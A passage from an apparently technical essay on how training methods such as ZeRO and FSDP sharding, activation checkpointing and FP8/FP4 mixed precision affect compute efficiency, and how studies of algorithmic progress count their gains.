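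Unlike in tensor parallelism, this traffic depends on the size of the model, not the amount of text processed. If a chip processes twice as many sequences per step, it does twice the arithmetic for the same transfer. Chips can also fetch the next layer's weights while computing the current layer, because those weights don't depend on the current layer's output. In tensor parallelism, the next block has to wait for the all-reduce.

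### Why the update stays the same

Adam updates each parameter separately, using only the parameter's old value, its gradient and its two running averages. Any chip can do this calculation if it has the right gradient, and the reduce-scatter provides the same sum that an all-reduce would. Apart from rounding, a model trained with stage 3 therefore goes through the same sequence of weights as one trained with ordinary data parallelism on chips with enough memory, and has the same loss after a given number of FLOP.

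Other optimizers can be harder to shard. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes an implementation that joins a group of weight matrices into one long list and cuts the list into equal pieces, regardless of where each matrix ends. An optimizer that needs the length or structure of a whole matrix would then compute something different unless the chips exchange more data, which takes time. Muon is one such optimizer, and *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) is one attempt to combine it with full sharding.

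Sharding can also influence which optimizer a developer chooses. It would have removed the memory constraints that led Kaplan and colleagues to use Adafactor. Rajbhandari and colleagues suggest that ZeRO could make room for optimizers that use more memory than Adam but converge faster. If one of these reached a given loss with fewer FLOP, the whole gain would count as algorithmic progress due to the optimizer under the usual definition, even if the optimizer fit in memory only because of sharding.

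### What Rajbhandari and colleagues tested

The experiments used up to 400 NVIDIA V100 GPUs with 32 GB each, in servers of 16. The models were built like GPT-2 but with different widths and depths. The system included stages 1 and 2, along with methods for reducing activation memory and memory fragmentation. Rajbhandari and colleagues had not yet implemented stage 3, so they calculated the figures for that stage.

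In one comparison, 128 GPUs trained models without tensor or pipeline parallelism. Ordinary data parallelism could fit at most 1.4 billion parameters, with room for only one sequence per GPU, and ran at less than 20 teraFLOP/s per GPU. ZeRO could fit 13 billion parameters and averaged over 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The memory formulas were somewhat optimistic, as expected, since they leave out activations. They predict that stage 1 can fit 7.6 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, but the measured maximum was 6.2 billion.

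Combined with tensor parallelism inside each server, ZeRO could train models of up to 170 billion parameters. At 100 billion parameters, it ran at over 38 teraFLOP/s per GPU, about 30% of peak, or 15 petaFLOP/s across all 400 GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues report speeds up to ten times those of Megatron-LM alone. But that ratio reflects the slow baseline as much as ZeRO's own speed. To fit 100 billion parameters, Megatron-LM had to split every layer across 128 GPUs in eight servers, and the bandwidth per link drops from 300 GB/s within a server to 12.5 GB/s between servers.

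Another test measured how much each technique contributed, using 16-way tensor parallelism and a fixed batch size. With stage 1, the largest model that fit had 40 billion parameters. Dividing the stored activations among a server's GPUs raised this to 60 billion, and adding stage 2 raised it to 140 billion. Moving activations to the servers' ordinary memory added only another 10 billion.

Most of these were speed tests rather than complete training runs, but Microsoft did use the system to fully train one model, the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. It was the largest published language model in May 2020 and had the best result up to then on a standard test of text prediction. It had about twelve times as many parameters as ordinary data parallelism could fit on the same GPUs.

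### A memory saving that becomes a speed gain

When Rajbhandari and colleagues trained a model with 60 billion parameters on 64 to 400 GPUs, doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the speed. Each GPU usually gets a little slower as a cluster grows, because of communication between GPUs, but here each one got faster. The table suggests why. The memory column comes from applying the stage 2 formula to 3.75 billion parameters, each GPU's share under 16-way tensor parallelism, and the batch sizes are from the experiment.

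| GPUs | Copies of the model | Model states per GPU | Sequences per copy | Sequences per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 20.6 GB | 16 | 64 |
| 128 | 8 | 14.1 GB | 48 | 384 |
| 256 | 16 | 10.8 GB | 48 | 768 |
| 400 | 25 | 9.6 GB | 64 | 1,600 |

Sharing the model states among more copies of the model reduces the memory they take up on each GPU by 11 GB. That leaves space for the activations of four times as many sequences per copy. Processing more sequences at once makes the matrix multiplications larger, which GPUs handle more efficiently, and each exchange of gradients covers more text.

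The effect has a limit, because no GPU can exceed its peak speed. Growth was faster than linear partly because the GPUs started with too little memory to run near that peak. The number of sequences per step also rose 25-fold, and exceeding the critical batch size would waste data. Rajbhandari and colleagues considered their batches still small enough to be harmless. This is plausible, since OpenAI used about as many sequences per step for GPT-3, a larger model.

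This gain is part of utilization in the formula for effective compute. *veScale* (2025) compared newer training systems and found a similar gain. Systems with all three stages of ZeRO could use less tensor parallelism and a larger batch per device than Megatron-LM, and *veScale* attributes its own speed advantage over Megatron-LM mainly to this difference.

### Fully sharded data parallelism

PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine learning libraries, added built-in support for sharding in version 1.11, called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). FSDP corresponds to ZeRO's third stage. In early tests, it could train a trillion-parameter model at 84 teraFLOP/s per NVIDIA A100 GPU, or 27% of the GPU's peak.

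FSDP divides the model into units, typically of one or a few layers. Before a unit's forward pass, the chips gather its complete weights. After the computation, each chip deletes the weights it gathered from other chips. The chips gather the weights again for the backward pass, then reduce-scatter the gradients. A chip therefore needs memory for its share of the model states and for the largest unit. One GPT-3 layer has about 1.8 billion parameters, or 3.6 GB of 16-bit weights. On 512 GPUs, each GPU's share of the model states takes another 5.5 GB.

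Zhao and colleagues at Meta tested FSDP on A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. It was about as fast as ordinary data parallelism for models of 611 million and 2.28 billion parameters, and the next model, with 11.3 billion, fit in memory only with FSDP. They also trained a model of GPT-3's size on 128 to 512 GPUs, where fetching weights early made training about 18% faster. Training can slow down a lot when a model barely fits in memory. With 128 GPUs and two sequences per GPU, the GPT-3-sized model barely fit, and the software spent so much time finding free memory that the backward pass took 86% of each step instead of the usual 67%.

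Full sharding involves every chip in every transfer, which is a disadvantage in large clusters. Hybrid sharding divides the chips into groups. Each group splits one complete set of model states among its chips and exchanges only gradients with the other groups. If a group is one server with eight GPUs, the traffic between servers falls from about 3N numbers per GPU to 2N/8, a twelfth as much. But each GPU has to store an eighth of the model states instead of perhaps a thousandth. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second (presumably per GPU) when the cluster grew from 16 servers to 60. With groups of ten servers, throughput recovered to 5,400.

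Sharding can be partial. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Memory and Communication Costs for Efficient Large Language Model Training*, point out that engineers can choose separately for the weights, gradients and optimizer states whether to copy them to every chip, divide them within a group of chips, or divide them across the whole cluster, which gives 27 combinations. They rule out 13 in which the optimizer states are less finely divided than the weights or gradients, because these take more memory without saving communication. They report that the right combination gives 1.19 to 2.5 times the throughput of ZeRO.

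Opinions of sharding have changed. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) considered it less efficient than model parallelism on large clusters and better suited to fine-tuning with limited resources. They worked at NVIDIA, which develops Megatron-LM. *TorchTitan* (2024) described FSDP as often sufficient by itself on up to about 512 GPUs, beyond which tensor and pipeline parallelism help. In *The Endgame of FSDP Communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the current version of FSDP the "workhorse paradigm" for training models on hundreds to thousands of GPUs.

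Full sharding still has costs, however. Wang and colleagues found that merely rearranging data before and after transfers took up 6.4% of each step for a model with 70 billion parameters. Their own system shortened steps by up to 27% on 64 GPUs. They also show that this kind of overhead, as a share of the useful work, is proportional to

total parameters / (parameters used per token × tokens per GPU).

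Mixtures of experts do badly by this measure because the chips have to exchange all of the parameters but do arithmetic with only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an NVIDIA report.

Full sharding is also awkward to combine with pipeline parallelism, because a chip that deletes the weights it fetched from other chips after each micro-batch has to fetch them again for the next one. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping the weights of a whole pipeline stage in memory and sharding only the gradients and optimizer states. *Piper* (2026) found that common training systems still don't fully support such combinations. In one system, using the third stage of sharding with a pipeline saved little more memory than using the second.

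### Activation checkpointing

Training needs memory for activations as well as model states. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that activation checkpointing would reduce the activations in their GPT-2 example from 60 GB to about 8 GB. Together with 24 GB of model states, that would fill a 32 GB chip, so at any useful batch size, even the limit of about 1.4 billion parameters for ordinary data parallelism depends on checkpointing.

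Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, made the method practical for neural networks in general. Researchers who write software for computing derivatives had long known the underlying idea, and Chen and colleagues cite a version from 2000. Suppose a network has n layers of equal size. The chip divides them into k segments of n/k layers and stores only the output of each segment during the forward pass. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the chip runs that segment forward again from the stored output of the one before, keeps all the activations this time, computes the gradients and discards the activations. At any moment it has to store at most

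k + n/k

layers' worth of activations. This is smallest when k is the square root of n, which gives 2√n. A network with 100 layers needs 10 segments and stores 20 layers' worth instead of 100.

Activation checkpointing requires a second forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token. This raises the total for a training run from 6ND to 8ND, or by 33%. For GPT-3, the total would rise from 3.15 × 10²³ to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The gradients don't change, because the recomputed activations match the discarded ones.

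Chen and colleagues tested the method on image networks. With ordinary memory optimizations, their best GPU could train a network with about 200 layers. Checkpointing reduced the memory needed for the activations of a 1,000-layer network from 48 GB to 7 GB, and training took about 30% longer. They also showed that repeatedly dividing the segments into smaller ones reduces the memory further, until it grows only with the logarithm of n. The number of repeated forward passes then also grows with the logarithm of n, so they did not expect this version to be common.

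### Recomputing only what is cheap

For transformers, engineers usually don't bother with the square root. They store the input of every layer and recompute everything inside the layer, which Korthikanti and colleagues call full recomputation. Without any recomputation, they calculate that one layer's activations take up

sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes,

where a is the number of attention heads and the other letters have the same meanings as in the formula for tensor-parallel traffic. For GPT-3 this gives 2.9 GB per layer and sequence, or 275 GB for all 96 layers. Full recomputation needs only 2sbh bytes per layer, or 4.8 GB in all, plus up to 2.9 GB for the layer that the chip is recomputing.

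The second term of the formula comes from attention, which computes a score for every pair of tokens in every head. For GPT-3, 5as/h is 80, so the scores and the results derived from them make up 80 of the 114 parts. They use a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to compute, so Korthikanti and colleagues recompute only these and store everything else. This selective recomputation saves 70% of the activation memory for GPT-3 and 65% for MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters.

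They put the extra arithmetic at 2.7% for GPT-3 and 1.6% for MT-NLG, both far below 33%. Even these figures seem too high. The operations they list for the recomputed part add up to an increase of s/18h, or 0.9% for GPT-3, but their formula has s/6h, as if the chip also repeated that part of the backward pass.

They combine this with sequence parallelism, which removes a duplication that remains under tensor parallelism. Every chip still carries out the steps between the split matrices, such as normalization, in full, so every chip stores the same activations. Sequence parallelism gives each chip these activations for only some positions in the text. It replaces every all-reduce with a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, which together make up an all-reduce, so traffic does not increase. Rajbhandari and colleagues had reduced the same duplication by dividing stored activations among chips.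 For a model with 100 billion parameters, this cut stored activations from 33 GB to 2 GB per GPU.

Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters:

| Method | Forward and backward pass | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| No recomputation | 19.6 ms | |
| Full recomputation | 27.2 ms | 39% |
| Selective recomputation | 20.9 ms | 7% |
| Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism | 20.3 ms | 4% |

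For models with 530 billion and one trillion parameters, the extra time from recomputation fell from 36% to 2%, and complete training steps became 29% to 32% faster than with full recomputation.

Developers now often choose what to recompute case by case. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models that simulate the physical world, the default for these models is full recomputation, which adds about 33% to the FLOP per step. To reduce this, the developers rank operations by how many FLOP they save per byte of stored results, then store the results of the highest-ranked operations until the memory is full. Attention ranks highest. This is nearly the opposite of what worked for GPT-3, but *Cosmos 3* deals with much longer inputs, and the compute needed to redo attention grows with the square of the input's length, while the size of its output grows linearly. *TapeSAC* (2026) tries to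 automate the choice by having software find the least recomputation possible for any given amount of memory.

All these methods reproduce the discarded activations exactly. *Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) instead recomputes only the most important two-thirds of the components in the chosen layers and approximates the rest. In a model with 488 million parameters, applying this to both attention and feed-forward blocks raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 2.5%, which adds about 0.025 to the loss. If the loss was around 2.7, and the relationship that Charles and colleagues found between loss and compute holds here, the increase is equivalent to losing roughly 17% of the training compute. Skipping a third of the second forward pass saves at most 8% of the arithmetic. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but on these numbers exact recomputation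 looks better.

### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

With activation checkpointing, chips execute more operations than training requires because they repeat some of them. Korthikanti and colleagues call the required operations model FLOP and the executed operations hardware FLOP. A whole run takes about 6ND model FLOP and, with full recomputation, about 8ND hardware FLOP. Model FLOP utilization, the measure used so far, is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into required operations. Hardware FLOP utilization also counts the repeated ones.

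The choice of measure can hide a large improvement. Korthikanti and colleagues tested a GPT-3-sized model on 64 GPUs. The table shows their step times and the utilization for full recomputation, calculated from those times.

| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 18.13 s | 13.75 s |
| Hardware FLOP utilization | 52% | 52.8% |
| Model FLOP utilization | 39% | 51.4% |

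Training became 32% faster, but the chips were about equally busy, as measured by hardware FLOP utilization. With full recomputation, they had spent a quarter of their operations repeating work.

Activation checkpointing can make a training run possible, but neither way of counting FLOP includes this benefit. If we count hardware FLOP, reaching the same training loss takes 8ND FLOP instead of 6ND, so efficiency per FLOP falls from 1 to 0.75. If we count model FLOP, the total stays at 6ND and efficiency per FLOP doesn't change. The extra work appears only as lower utilization. Both counts compare the run with one on a chip that has enough memory for all the activations. In 2016 no such chip existed for a network with 1,000 layers, so the real alternative was a smaller network.

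Selective recomputation, by contrast, looks like algorithmic progress of about 1.3 times over full recomputation when measured in hardware FLOP, but it only removes computation that checkpointing had added.

Effective compute is the same under either convention if it is used consistently. With full recomputation, hardware FLOP utilization is 4/3 as high as model FLOP utilization, but efficiency per hardware FLOP is 3/4 as high as efficiency per model FLOP, so the differences cancel. Combining hardware FLOP utilization with efficiency per model FLOP overstates effective compute by a third. This is an easy mistake with published figures. For example, Zhao and colleagues report 55% to 60% "GPU hardware utilization" for their model of GPT-3's size, which they trained with activation checkpointing. If that includes the repeated forward pass, as the wording suggests, model FLOP utilization was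 about 42% to 45%.

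## Is mixed precision a software gain or a hardware gain?

Mixed-precision training speeds up most operations by using fewer bits per number, whereas activation checkpointing adds operations. Unlike sharding, mixed precision changes the calculation slightly, because shorter numbers need more rounding. Most of the speed gain requires chips with circuits for the shorter format, so it is hard to say whether to credit the hardware or the software.

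### Range and precision

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent sets the power of two, so more exponent bits give a wider range. The mantissa holds the digits, so more mantissa bits give finer steps between neighbouring numbers. In the table, E and M in a format's name stand for exponent and mantissa bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value above zero | Step just above 1 |
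|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

FP4 has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To use this format, software divides each group of numbers by a shared scale factor so that the largest becomes 6. If the largest number in a group is 0.012, the scale factor is 0.002, and the positive values the group can contain are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.012. Positive numbers below 0.0005 are rounded to zero. Smaller groups lose less information because one very large number affects fewer others.

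### Training with 16 bits

The standard recipe comes from *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), by Narang, Diamos and colleagues at Baidu and NVIDIA. The recipe adds three safeguards to FP16 arithmetic.

One part of mixed-precision training is a 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master copy. Suppose a weight is 1 and the optimizer subtracts 0.0001. The next FP16 number below 1 is about 0.9995, so 0.9999 rounds back to 1, and the weight stays there even after thousands of identical updates. BF16 has even coarser steps. The 32-bit copy adds up the small changes until they are large enough to show in the 16-bit weight. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech model without the master copy, it lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the master copy matters most for long runs and small learning rates, and that short fine-tuning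 runs often work without it.

Another safeguard, loss scaling, keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. A gradient of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, for example, rounds to zero in FP16 because it is too far below the format's smallest positive value. If the software multiplies the loss by 8 before the backward pass, every gradient becomes eight times as large, and this one becomes 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which FP16 can store. Before the update, the software converts the gradient to 32 bits and divides it by 8, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ again.

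If the factor is too large, some gradients exceed 65,504 and become infinite. Software therefore usually adjusts the factor during training. It raises the factor after a run of successful steps, and after an overflow it skips the update and lowers the factor. In tests by Narang and colleagues, an object detector called Multibox SSD failed to train without loss scaling. With a factor of 8, it scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. BF16 has the same exponent range as FP32, so it doesn't need loss scaling, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains.

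The last safeguard is to add up the products in a matrix multiplication in 32 bits, even when the numbers being multiplied have 16.

With these safeguards and the same training settings, six image classifiers scored between 0.01 percentage points below and 0.28 points above their FP32 versions. The largest model tested, the Mandarin one, had only 215 million parameters, but the evidence supports the claim that loss per FLOP doesn't change at 16 bits.

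### Where the savings are

With Adam, the model states take as much memory in mixed precision as in full FP32 training. FP32 training stores the weight, the gradient and the two running averages at 4 bytes each, or 16 bytes per parameter. Mixed precision also takes 16 bytes, because the master copy of the weights uses up the memory that the shorter weights and gradients save.

Training with 4-bit arithmetic can take even more memory. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports keeping 16-bit weights alongside 32-bit master weights, gradients and running averages, for a total of 18 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek saved 4 bytes per parameter by storing Adam's two averages in BF16, and saw no loss of performance.

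Most of the memory saving comes from activations, which take up half as much space in 16 bits as in 32. Chips also move less data. With full sharding, the 7.5-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would transfer 90 GB per chip per step in 32 bits, twice as much as in 16. Arithmetic is faster too. Narang and colleagues put the 16-bit speed of GPUs at the time at two to eight times the 32-bit speed.

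### Eight bits

DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in DeepSeek-V3, which in theory doubles their speed compared with BF16. It kept more sensitive parts, such as attention and the router, in BF16 or FP32. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares FP8 with BF16 on two smaller mixture-of-experts models, one with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with 230 billion parameters trained on about 0.9 trillion tokens. The difference in loss stayed below 0.25%, which DeepSeek considered within the normal variation between runs.

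The conversion used for DiLoCo treats a 1% higher loss as equivalent to losing about 19% of the compute. A 0.25% higher loss is then equivalent to losing about 5%, so FP8 was at least 0.95 times as efficient per FLOP as BF16.

DeepSeek's engineers had to work around a weakness in their chips to train in FP8. NVIDIA's H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers wrote software that moves the partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. They also gave each group of 128 activations its own scale factor. A 16-billion-parameter model failed to train when they grouped the activation gradients more coarsely, in blocks of 128 by 128.

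### Four bits

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, can do 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format gives every 16 numbers an 8-bit scale factor and each matrix an additional 32-bit one. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 run. The NVFP4 run's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

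The recipe keeps about 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, in 16 bits. It also rounds gradients stochastically, so 2.3 becomes 3 with a probability of 30% and 2 otherwise, which makes the average correct. Ordinary rounding would always turn 2.3 into 2, which adds up to a systematic error. Before the chip computes the weight gradients, the software applies a random Hadamard transform, which mixes neighbouring numbers to spread a very large one over the whole group. Removing any of these elements made the loss worse.

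NVIDIA has since used 4-bit training for much larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports gaps relative to BF16 of less than 1% for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, and less than 0.6% for one that uses 8 billion. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes stable training on up to 25 trillion tokens. The largest model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

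For Ultra, NVIDIA had no complete BF16 run to compare with. It took copies of the model at three points during training, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap below 0.4%. This method could miss lasting damage, because the copies started from weights that 4-bit training had produced.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) made more direct comparisons by training complete models in BF16 and in several versions of NVFP4, each on up to a trillion tokens. Their best recipe ended with gaps from BF16 below 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and below 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. When they put every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training failed after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes also didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked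 better at first, so short tests of 4-bit methods are weak evidence about long runs.

The last column of the table converts the gaps into compute-equivalent gains in the same way as for DeepSeek.

| Model | Tokens | Comparison | Loss gap | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek test model, 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | FP8 with BF16 | below 0.25% | above 0.95 |
| DeepSeek test model, 230 billion | 0.9 trillion | FP8 with BF16 | below 0.25% | above 0.95 |
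| NVIDIA, 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 with FP8 | about 1.5% | 0.73 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 with BF16 | below 1.2% | above 0.78 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 with BF16 | below 0.81% | above 0.84 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 with BF16 copies | below 0.4% | above 0.92 |

The conversion is rough because it comes from models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and most of the models here were trained on far more. The one direct check comes from a model with 8 billion parameters that NVIDIA trained in both NVFP4 and MXFP4, a 4-bit format with coarser scale factors shared by 32 numbers. The gap to BF16 was around 2.5% for MXFP4 and 1.5% for NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. The conversion predicts 23% more compute, so it may understate the penalties.

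Loss per FLOP gets worse below 16 bits, slightly with FP8 and more with FP4. A study that counts only the FLOP needed to reach a given loss would record the move to 4 bits as a small step backwards. The benchmark results of the 12-billion-parameter model hardly show this. The FP4 version scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 version, and did better on some other tests and worse on coding. Benchmark scores are noisy, so a difference of a quarter in compute can easily be too small to show up.

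Developers can also recover much of the performance lost to low precision by switching to higher precision near the end of training. *Dory1.0-4B* was trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then in BF16.

### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict the penalty for using fewer bits. They trained 465 models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens, and checked the predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion. In their formula, a model trained with P bits behaves like a smaller one:

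N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))³.

N_eff is the effective number of parameters, and the constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The formula has a cube because rounding reduces the effective size three times, once each for the weights, the activations and the attention calculation. N_eff then replaces N in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss equation. If developers can choose the best balance of parameters and data, the lowest loss they can reach depends only on N_eff × D. Efficiency per FLOP is then N_eff/N.

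Kumar and colleagues assume that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its number of bits, so an 8-bit operation uses half as much as a 16-bit one. The table uses their fitted constants, which differ for weights, activations and attention.

| Bits | N_eff/N | Gain per FLOP over 16 bits | Gain over 16 bits at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
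| 7 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

This reproduces their conclusion that 7 or 8 bits is best. But the answer depends on the chip. By NVIDIA's figures, Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, and 8.75 times as fast at 4 bits, rather than two and four times. At those speeds, the gain at equal cost would be 3.6 for 8 bits and 1.7 for 4 bits.

The predicted efficiency of 0.19 for 4 bits is far below what the large training runs achieved. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the setup, and theirs was simple. They rounded to integers and used one scale factor for a whole activation matrix, while NVIDIA's recipe uses one for every 16 numbers and leaves attention and the last layers in higher precision. But they rounded only in the forward pass, which should have hurt efficiency less. Much of the difference probably comes from better training methods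 and number formats, though the larger models may also tolerate rounding better.

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula of Kumar and colleagues fits short floating-point formats poorly. It proposes a law with separate terms for exponent bits, mantissa bits and the size of the groups that share a scale factor, based on 366 training runs with 41 to 679 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens. It estimates that the most efficient precision is between 4 and 8 bits. In this law, the penalty for low precision grows with the ratio of training data to model size, so beyond a certain point more data raises the loss.

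The evidence from larger models is mixed. Agrusa and colleagues saw the gap grow throughout training when every layer used 4 bits. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the gap just after the switch to BF16 was similar at 5 trillion tokens (0.27%), 10 trillion (0.28%) and 16 trillion (0.25%). Little theory exists to settle the question, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) calls the understanding of low-precision scaling "predominantly empirical".

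### One gain with two causes

A FLOP count gives a 4-bit operation the same weight as a 32-bit one, although a chip that supports the 4-bit format can do many more 4-bit operations per second. The speed gain requires both such a chip and a training method that works at the lower precision.

Training in FP8 took more than a chip that supports it. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), NVIDIA's software had supported FP8 training for some time, but no open large model had used it before DeepSeek-V3. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier methods were too unstable to save money, citing DeepSeek's need to write its own low-level code as evidence. A low-precision method also needs a suitable chip to save time. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run simulated 4-bit rounding on 16-bit arithmetic, so it showed that the model could learn but saved no time.

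The Rubin GPU can serve as an example because its peak speed exactly doubles from 8 bits to 4, from 17.5 × 10¹⁵ to 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these GPUs for 30 days at 40% utilization. In 8 bits they perform 1.81 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 4 bits twice as many. If 4-bit efficiency per FLOP is 0.73, as in the 12-billion-parameter run, effective compute rises to 2.65 × 10²⁵, a gain of 1.46. The company can enter this gain in its accounts in at least three ways:

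| Run and method of accounting | Peak speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Utilization | Efficiency per FLOP | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit run | 17.5 | 40% | 1 | 1.81 × 10²⁵ |
| 4-bit run, compared with the 4-bit peak | 35 | 40% | 0.73 | 2.65 × 10²⁵ |
| 4-bit run, compared with the 8-bit peak | 17.5 | 80% | 0.73 | 2.65 × 10²⁵ |
| 4-bit run, two operations counted as one | 17.5 | 40% | 1.46 | 2.65 × 10²⁵ |

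If the company compares the run with the 4-bit peak, the gain looks like better hardware, partly offset by a worse algorithm. If it keeps using the 8-bit peak, the gain looks like better utilization. The utilization that Tao and colleagues reported includes a gain of this kind, from 8-bit arithmetic. If the company counts two 4-bit operations as one, an approach similar to Kumar and colleagues' compute formula, the whole gain looks like algorithmic progress.

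In practice the gain would be smaller, because only some of the work speeds up. *Dory1.0-4B* reports a measured speedup of about 20% over BF16, although Blackwell's peak 4-bit throughput is four or six times its 16-bit peak, depending on the chip. A 20% speedup would do little more than offset a loss gap of 0.8%. With Ultra's gap of 0.4%, the gain would be about 10%. Larger models may benefit more, because they spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications.

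The 1.46-fold gain depends on both the chip's 4-bit circuits and the new training method, so no measurement can show how much of it belongs to the chip. An otherwise identical chip without those circuits would gain nothing from the method, and without the method, 4-bit training would fail and the company would go back to 8 bits. Whichever is added second seems to contribute the full 1.46, so crediting both in full counts the gain twice. An equal split, which is only a convention, would give each a factor of 1.21, the square root of 1.46.

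*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, discusses a similar case, in which a new chip and work on the training method together cut the price by a factor of 1.3. It favours counting this as a hardware gain, because an outsider would see only that the company had switched to chips with a higher peak speed per dollar. That approach is practical, but it can date the gain too early. DeepSeek's chips had a high FP8 peak from the start, but developers needed better methods before they could make full use of it.

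Techniques can also move from software into hardware. DeepSeek applied scale factors to small groups of numbers in software, and Blackwell does this in its circuits. Hardware can also raise efficiency per FLOP. NVFP4 and MXFP4 run at the same speed on Blackwell, but MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss. By the usual definition, switching from MXFP4 to NVFP4 is algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.36, although it depends on a number format that NVIDIA built into the chip.

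Improvements to the training recipe are easier to classify. Agrusa and colleagues reduced the loss gap of their 30-billion-parameter model by 0.36 percentage points compared with NVIDIA's earlier recipe, using the same format and the same kind of GPU. The improvement is equivalent to about 8% more compute and counts as algorithmic progress under all three accounting methods.

The gains from shorter formats can't continue for long. Developers have halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, and can halve it only twice more before they reach a single bit.

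## How do studies of algorithmic progress treat these methods?

Sharding, model parallelism and activation checkpointing leave a model's loss unchanged apart from rounding, and very short number formats raise it slightly. Most studies of algorithmic progress measure how many FLOP it takes to reach a given loss or accuracy, so their estimates leave out the gains from these methods. The omission isn't always deliberate, since several studies list systems advances as examples of algorithmic progress but use a measure that can't detect them.

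### Why the gain is exactly 1

Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on D tokens. The training compute is C = 6ND, and by the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss depends only on N and D. The developer then finds a better way to lay out the model on the chips and repeats the run. N and D are the same, so C and L are too. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the compute that the old layout would need to reach the same loss. The old layout reaches it with the same N and D, so

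C′/C = 6ND/6ND = 1.

This calculation doesn't include the speed of the run. The gain is 1 whether the new layout shortens training from 90 days to 30 or leaves it at 90.

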